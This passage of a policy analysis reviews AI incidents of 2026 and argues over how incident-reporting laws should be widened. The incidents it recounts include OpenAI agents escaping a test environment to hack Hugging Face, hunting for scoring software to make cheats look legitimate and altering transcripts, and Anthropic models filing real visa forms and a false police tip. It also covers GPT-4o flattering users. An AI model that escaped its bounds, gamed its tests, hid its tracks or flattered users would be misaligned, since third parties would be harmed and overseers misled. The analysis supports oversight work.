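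The two investigations agree that impossible tasks were an important cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to find the solutions at Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. This disagreement affects the repair, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that is looking for the scoring software.

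OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In at least one training run behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and sometimes earned a reward for it. This is a plausible cause, but the evidence is a trend OpenAI found in its past records, and it did not train a second model without those rewards for comparison.

The outside investigation was valuable but limited:

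- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators looked almost entirely at the last week of it.
- They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Its safeguards, its response, its planned repairs and the later attack on its own systems were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.
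- They could not run the research model themselves.
- They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

OpenAI paid them no fee but provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. Their findings on how the agents behaved deserve considerable trust. Nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of how well OpenAI responded, so the dates and decisions above come mostly from its own account.

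#### Repair and review

OpenAI's plan addresses most of what went wrong. The company is isolating risky tests more strictly, removing most of their routes to the internet, and extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Perhaps the most useful change is that staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas the default on 27 June was to continue.

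Some of this was still unfinished in August, including a tool for stopping tests across the whole company. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company knew what to look for when it made the comparison, and the next incident may be different.

OpenAI also found in early experiments that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99 per cent when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. Testing a model's full ability requires turning off the filters that block hacking, but not obviously leaving out an instruction to stay within bounds, so OpenAI could perhaps have had most of this protection from the start.

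The plan has four parts: security, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response. None covers Hugging Face's costs for investigating the attack, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Like most of the guidance, the plan has no step for remedying harm to outsiders.

#### Communication

Hugging Face communicated well. It announced the breach within days and said it was still finding out whether the agents had reached customers' data. It told users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, promised to contact anyone affected, and reported the attack to the police.

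OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened on the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. It had also told JFrog, the maker of the shared service, about the first weakness on 6 July. But Hugging Face did not hear from OpenAI until nine days after the first break-in, and had to investigate an unknown attacker in the meantime. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the earlier signals became public in August, when OpenAI staff said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the activity had begun in May.

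On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The courts have not yet ruled. The published dates could help either side, because the June alert suggests that OpenAI had been warned, but the agents' final escape used a weakness that nobody had known about.

### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic's incidents did less damage but took longer to find. On 30 July 2026 it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the machines connected, and neither the company nor its testing partner had noticed. Anthropic then searched its old records for similar cases on a very large scale, a step that companies can easily skip.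 The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the findings, including a model that had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

In October Anthropic disclosed the 20 incomplete visa applications that its model had filed with the State Department. One dates from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The public learned of them on 9 October, more than four months after the first. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip sent to the Philadelphia police. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that the agents had also tried to access a range of government websites.

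If Anthropic had found the May application within a few weeks and fixed the cause, it could have prevented the other 19. The harm stayed small partly by luck, because the department had not processed any of the applications by the time they were discovered.

The August applications also came after Anthropic had publicly identified the remedy. In its July account, Anthropic wrote that checking every internet connection before a test and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. That account concerned security tests, whereas filling in a form is an ordinary office task. Anthropic may have applied the lesson too narrowly, or may not have had time to apply it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described the analysis of the summer's security incidents as still unfinished.

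Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these incidents itself, because outsiders might never have connected a few unfinished forms with an AI test. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the disclosure to the administration's demand that AI developers report such incidents immediately. The White House called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). Other companies could wrongly conclude that candour brings trouble.

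Anthropic has since revised how it evaluates models. It is harder to judge whether that is enough, because the company has not published its procedures for deciding when an incident must be reported to senior managers, victims or the government. Representative Greg Casar asked for them in a follow-up letter, and complained that the company's earlier reply did not address whether it would guarantee no recurrence. No developer could honestly guarantee that, but Anthropic could publish the procedures, which would show who should have been told about the first application in May.

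### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

A company can also respond quickly when no AI law requires it to report anything. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. A chatbot that endorses whatever it hears can encourage someone who is in a mental health crisis or planning something reckless.

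According to OpenAI's account, published on 2 May 2025, the company decided over the weekend that the update had gone wrong. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which immediately reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete around four days after the update's full release. It was sensible to apply the quick, partial fix before the slower, more complete one.

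OpenAI responded this quickly largely because the fault was visible and easy to stop. Millions of people could see it in their own conversations, and many posted examples online, which put pressure on the company. OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers and had kept a working earlier version. None of this was true of the message board in the Hugging Face case. Only OpenAI's staff could have seen that board, and public pressure does nothing about a fault the public can't see.

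OpenAI's investigation was prompt and fairly candid. Besides the combined changes described earlier, the company pointed to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It also admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measured results were good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, but it promised to add one and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when other measurements are good.

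OpenAI contained this fault well, explained it within a week and changed its procedures. But it had misjudged the warning before the release, much as it would misjudge the alert of 27 June a year later. Its account also describes no attempt to find or warn people who had acted on the model's bad advice during those four days. Restoring the old version protected later users, but people the chatbot had already encouraged to make harmful decisions may never have learned that the encouragement came from a fault.

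## Should the duties reach further?

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it, victims that noticed an intrusion, or journalists who asked. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Several groups now want the law to give companies less choice over disclosure, but they disagree about which events companies should have to report, who should investigate them, and which organisations the duties should cover.

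### Which events should companies report?

California did not require OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to the Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

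The breach injured nobody, so it could have qualified only under SB 53's fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the breach against each part of that definition:

- **Deception of the developer.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Investigators later found altered transcripts, which makes this condition easier to meet.
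- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this condition too. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the opposite view, that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.
- **A materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because a breach that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is far removed from what the act calls catastrophic.

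Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. A company may need a full investigation to learn whether its model was deceptive or the risk had risen, yet it is supposed to report to the state before it has that information.

Legislators changed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). One change narrowed the definition of an incident by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

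#### The case for near misses and internal testing

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Near misses matter partly because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. It also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

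Internal testing matters because companies may run their most capable models there with the fewest safeguards, and outsiders are least likely to hear about what happens there. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents contained inside a laboratory, which can stay hidden.

The Hugging Face case supports the argument, but only if the deadline is short. On 5 July, six days before the break-in began, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A report on that discovery would have been due on 8 July under New York's 72-hour deadline, but not until 20 July under California's 15-day deadline, when the attack was over. Even with the shorter deadline, somebody at the authority would have had to read the report, see the danger and persuade OpenAI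 not to resume its tests.

OpenAI has proposed a smaller extension. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, the law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The table applies this wording to three events of 2026. Only California's finding on the break-in is official, and the other entries are plain readings of each rule.

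| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Near misses and internal testing included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of a service inside OpenAI | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Almost certainly not | Probably not, as it got past no security controls | Yes |

OpenAI's wording would cover the event that became public anyway, but probably not the earlier warning sign inside the company, which an authority could learn about only from OpenAI.

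#### Would reports swamp the authorities?

The Office of Emergency Services told Pho that SB 53 is not meant to collect reports of every cyber incident at AI companies. Its caution is reasonable. Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold can flood the system with low-value reports.

The number of reports depends mostly on how the law defines a near miss. Suppose the largest developers together have ten harmful incidents a year, with 300 near misses for each incident. An authority would receive 3,000 near-miss reports a year, and a staff of about 14 analysts could give each report one analyst's full day. But if every blocked connection counted as a near miss, a single developer whose agents take a million actions a day, with one in ten thousand blocked, would send 36,500 reports a year. Nearly all of them would be about safeguards that worked. The US agencies' definition avoids much of this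 problem because it requires a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

Companies could also report less serious events in batches. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for many events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. California already has a suitable channel, since SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary could include a count and short description of near misses. Batched reports would come too late for an agent that is still attacking somebody or a near miss that could recur within days, so these need immediate notice.

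Vague wording is a bigger danger than volume. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the United States has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed CIRCIA. Companies can also exploit loose definitions. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told the US road-safety regulator that defects did not exist or were unrelated to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the same defects. Wei and Heim also cite a study of state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting. Some companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. SB 53's exclusion for tests could allow similar evasion if a company calls almost any internal use an evaluation.

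#### Would a wider duty discourage candour?

California's treatment of OpenAI gives companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents. The state's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and then sued it over the breach, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI had less freedom to stay quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told the police. But a company whose agents had harmed nobody outside it could conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

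Arnold and Llerena argue that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A mandatory duty partly corrects this, because every company has to report. But it could still discourage companies from looking for incidents, since they need to report only what they discover. Anthropic found embarrassing cases by searching hundreds of millions of old transcripts, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. This makes OpenAI's suggestion of compulsory monitoring more valuable than its definition.

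GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

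The aviation model may not transfer to AI. A similar scheme for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical information and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting schemes. They also say that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that separates the two by requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while making reports of near misses voluntary.

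That division works in aviation, where pilots and mechanics can report what their employer would rather hide. It would work less well for an AI laboratory, where the company that had the near miss may be the only one able to report it. A better compromise is to require companies to report the most serious near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment, but protect those reports from use in penalties. The protection should not cover harm to outsiders, or Hugging Face could lose the evidence it needs to recover its costs.

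### Who should investigate?

Companies mostly investigate their own AI incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) says the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply with SB 53, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined the bill, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The EU's AI Office can demand information, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with the rest of the industry.

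GovAI's brief therefore recommends that the law do five further things:

- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and check that they do it;
- ensure that lessons reach the whole industry.

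Most of these correspond to a gap in the July case. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it, and the outside investigators had incomplete transcripts and a narrow remit. Shortly after the breach, Arnold and Llerena listed the questions a proper inquiry should answer, including whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI. Those incidents should have warned it, as OpenAI partly concedes, but the public learned this from OpenAI and not from the independent investigation.

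#### Speed and expertise

Company teams can contain an incident much faster than outsiders. On 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled hundreds of storage areas within hours. Outsiders could not have done this because they would first have had to learn how the system worked, and requiring an official to approve each step would make the harm worse. That speed matters for containment, but an independent investigation can start a week later if the company has kept the evidence, so the rule on preserving data is the most urgent of GovAI's proposals.

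The shortage of investigators is harder to overcome. Wei and Heim describe AI incident investigation as immature. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar problem with a proposal for compulsory government tests before a model's release. Under the proposal, developers could release the model if the testing agency missed its deadline, so the tests would have little force unless the agency had enough staff. A compulsory investigation with too few investigators could be worse than none if it let a company announce that the government had found nothing wrong.

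The same few people also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, which advises California on implementing SB 53, lists one author as now working for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and an adviser as having joined OpenAI. These moves show why investigators need rules on conflicts of interest, though they don't discredit the report. The report urges California to get better at evaluating AI systems and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how officials sort that information as one of the most important early decisions. A wider duty to report would achieve little without staff who can recognise the one report of a dangerous incident among many.

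#### Cost and secrecy

Cost is a weak objection to requiring investigations by the largest developers. The outside analysis of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of computing. Ten such investigations a year would cost about $4 million in computing, which is little for companies with billions in revenue. The cost would matter more if the law required an investigation after every near miss, but GovAI does not propose that.

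Protecting sensitive information is a more serious concern. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the Assembly committee that even summaries of risk assessments, if the state failed to protect them, could help criminals or foreign adversaries. An investigator would see far more than a summary, including unrepaired weaknesses and perhaps the model itself. The investigator could work at the company's premises, as the investigators OpenAI invited did, and publish the causes without the details an attacker needs. But the company should not have the final say on what to remove, because it could also remove embarrassing findings.

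Too much secrecy would also defeat the purpose. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what an agency may share about companies' internal use of models, since federal agencies may be better able to act on that information. The industry's own channel, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, is not yet a substitute. It covers only national security and public safety risks, and the Future of Life Institute found that details of how companies use it were unclear.

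#### An investigator without the power to punish

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency for investigating AI incidents. US aviation has had such an agency for decades, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate or fine anyone. Wei and Heim write that the NTSB lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and that companies are more willing to cooperate because they gain access to information about the accident. This approach would suit AI because engineers at a company such as OpenAI could explain their systems without controlling the scope of the inquiry.

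The comparison with aircraft accidents is weaker on evidence, because a crash leaves physical wreckage, whereas an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its agent and could delete it in seconds. An AI board would therefore need legal power to preserve and obtain records, even if it could not punish anyone. California's lawsuit may also force OpenAI to produce documents, but its purpose is to establish liability. It could end years from now in a confidential settlement, and other developers would then learn nothing from it.

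In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends the states' focus on transparency by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument gives little reason to oppose independent investigations, which don't prescribe any technology and would show which rules were out of date.

### Which organisations should the duties cover?

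The US state laws cover only developers that have used enormous amounts of computing on a model. Matias and Zhang (2026), who work with Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that this is too narrow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, they say a computing threshold cannot account for agents, whose danger depends on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they can reach. In the triage example, the same language model is far more dangerous when it ranks patients than when it corrects their spelling.

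Open-weight models are Matias and Zhang's other reason for wanting reporting to cover the whole supply chain. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so a duty that binds only the developer will miss most incidents. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also report that people had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that about half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

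These examples support different duties. A criminal who releases a worm will not report it, so the duty would fall on the victims, many of whom must already report under cybersecurity law. The agents are a better argument for widening AI law. PocketOS, a small company, lost its live database while using an agent for ordinary work, and no AI law in the United States required anyone to report it. Extending the law to small firms would make little difference for Meta's Muse agents, which Matias and Zhang say quickly reached more than four million users, because Meta is one of the world's largest technology companies. A broader definition of an incident could make a difference there.

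#### What industry says about small firms

Industry is divided on whether duties should depend on company size. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies from duties that Anthropic considered unnecessary for them. The Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups objected that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Legislators nevertheless raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The trade groups' argument resembles Matias and Zhang's, but the groups also wanted developers to have no duties for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. Unless those companies had a duty to report, that exemption would leave nobody responsible for reporting.

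The trade groups also complained that developers may not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The complaint is weak because SB 53 requires only a few basic facts and lets developers amend their reports. A 60-day correction period would undermine the deadline, since a company could report an incident 75 days after discovering it without paying a penalty. Such a period would be more reasonable for a two-person company that had missed a formality than for OpenAI.

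#### Users who cannot investigate

Reporting an incident is less of a burden on a small organisation than explaining its cause. The hospital can tell the software company in ten minutes that a patient waited four hours, which version of the tool was running and what it displayed, but it cannot explain the error because it has neither the model nor the training data. A law could therefore require deployers to give notice and keep their records, and leave the causal analysis to the provider or an independent investigator. Vietnam's Article 12 divides the duties in a similar way, although it extends the duty to report to every user.

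Individual users seem unlikely to contact an authority even if the law requires it. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a government agency. A more effective rule would require AI providers to offer an easy way to report harm and to pass serious cases on to an authority. Authorities could still accept reports directly from the public, because a provider may ignore a complaint that makes its product look bad.

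Evidence from medicine also favours putting the compulsory duty on manufacturers. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device makers send 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. Other people send fewer reports, but these can reveal incidents that the main source missed. A study of emergency departments found this when patients, their families and hospital risk managers reported incidents alongside medical staff.

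For open-weight models, the main duty has to fall on whoever offers the finished service, since the original developer may never hear of the incident. A hobbyist who runs a model at home could be exempt unless the system acts on other people's accounts or makes important decisions about them. This follows Matias and Zhang's idea of judging a system's risk by its autonomy, setting and tools. Such criteria are harder to check than a count of computing operations, and a small firm might not know whether it was covered. Matias and Zhang say no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They recommend systems that make reporting cheaper, which would help small firms more than large ones. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a simple example to follow, since it takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and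 forwards each to the right agency.
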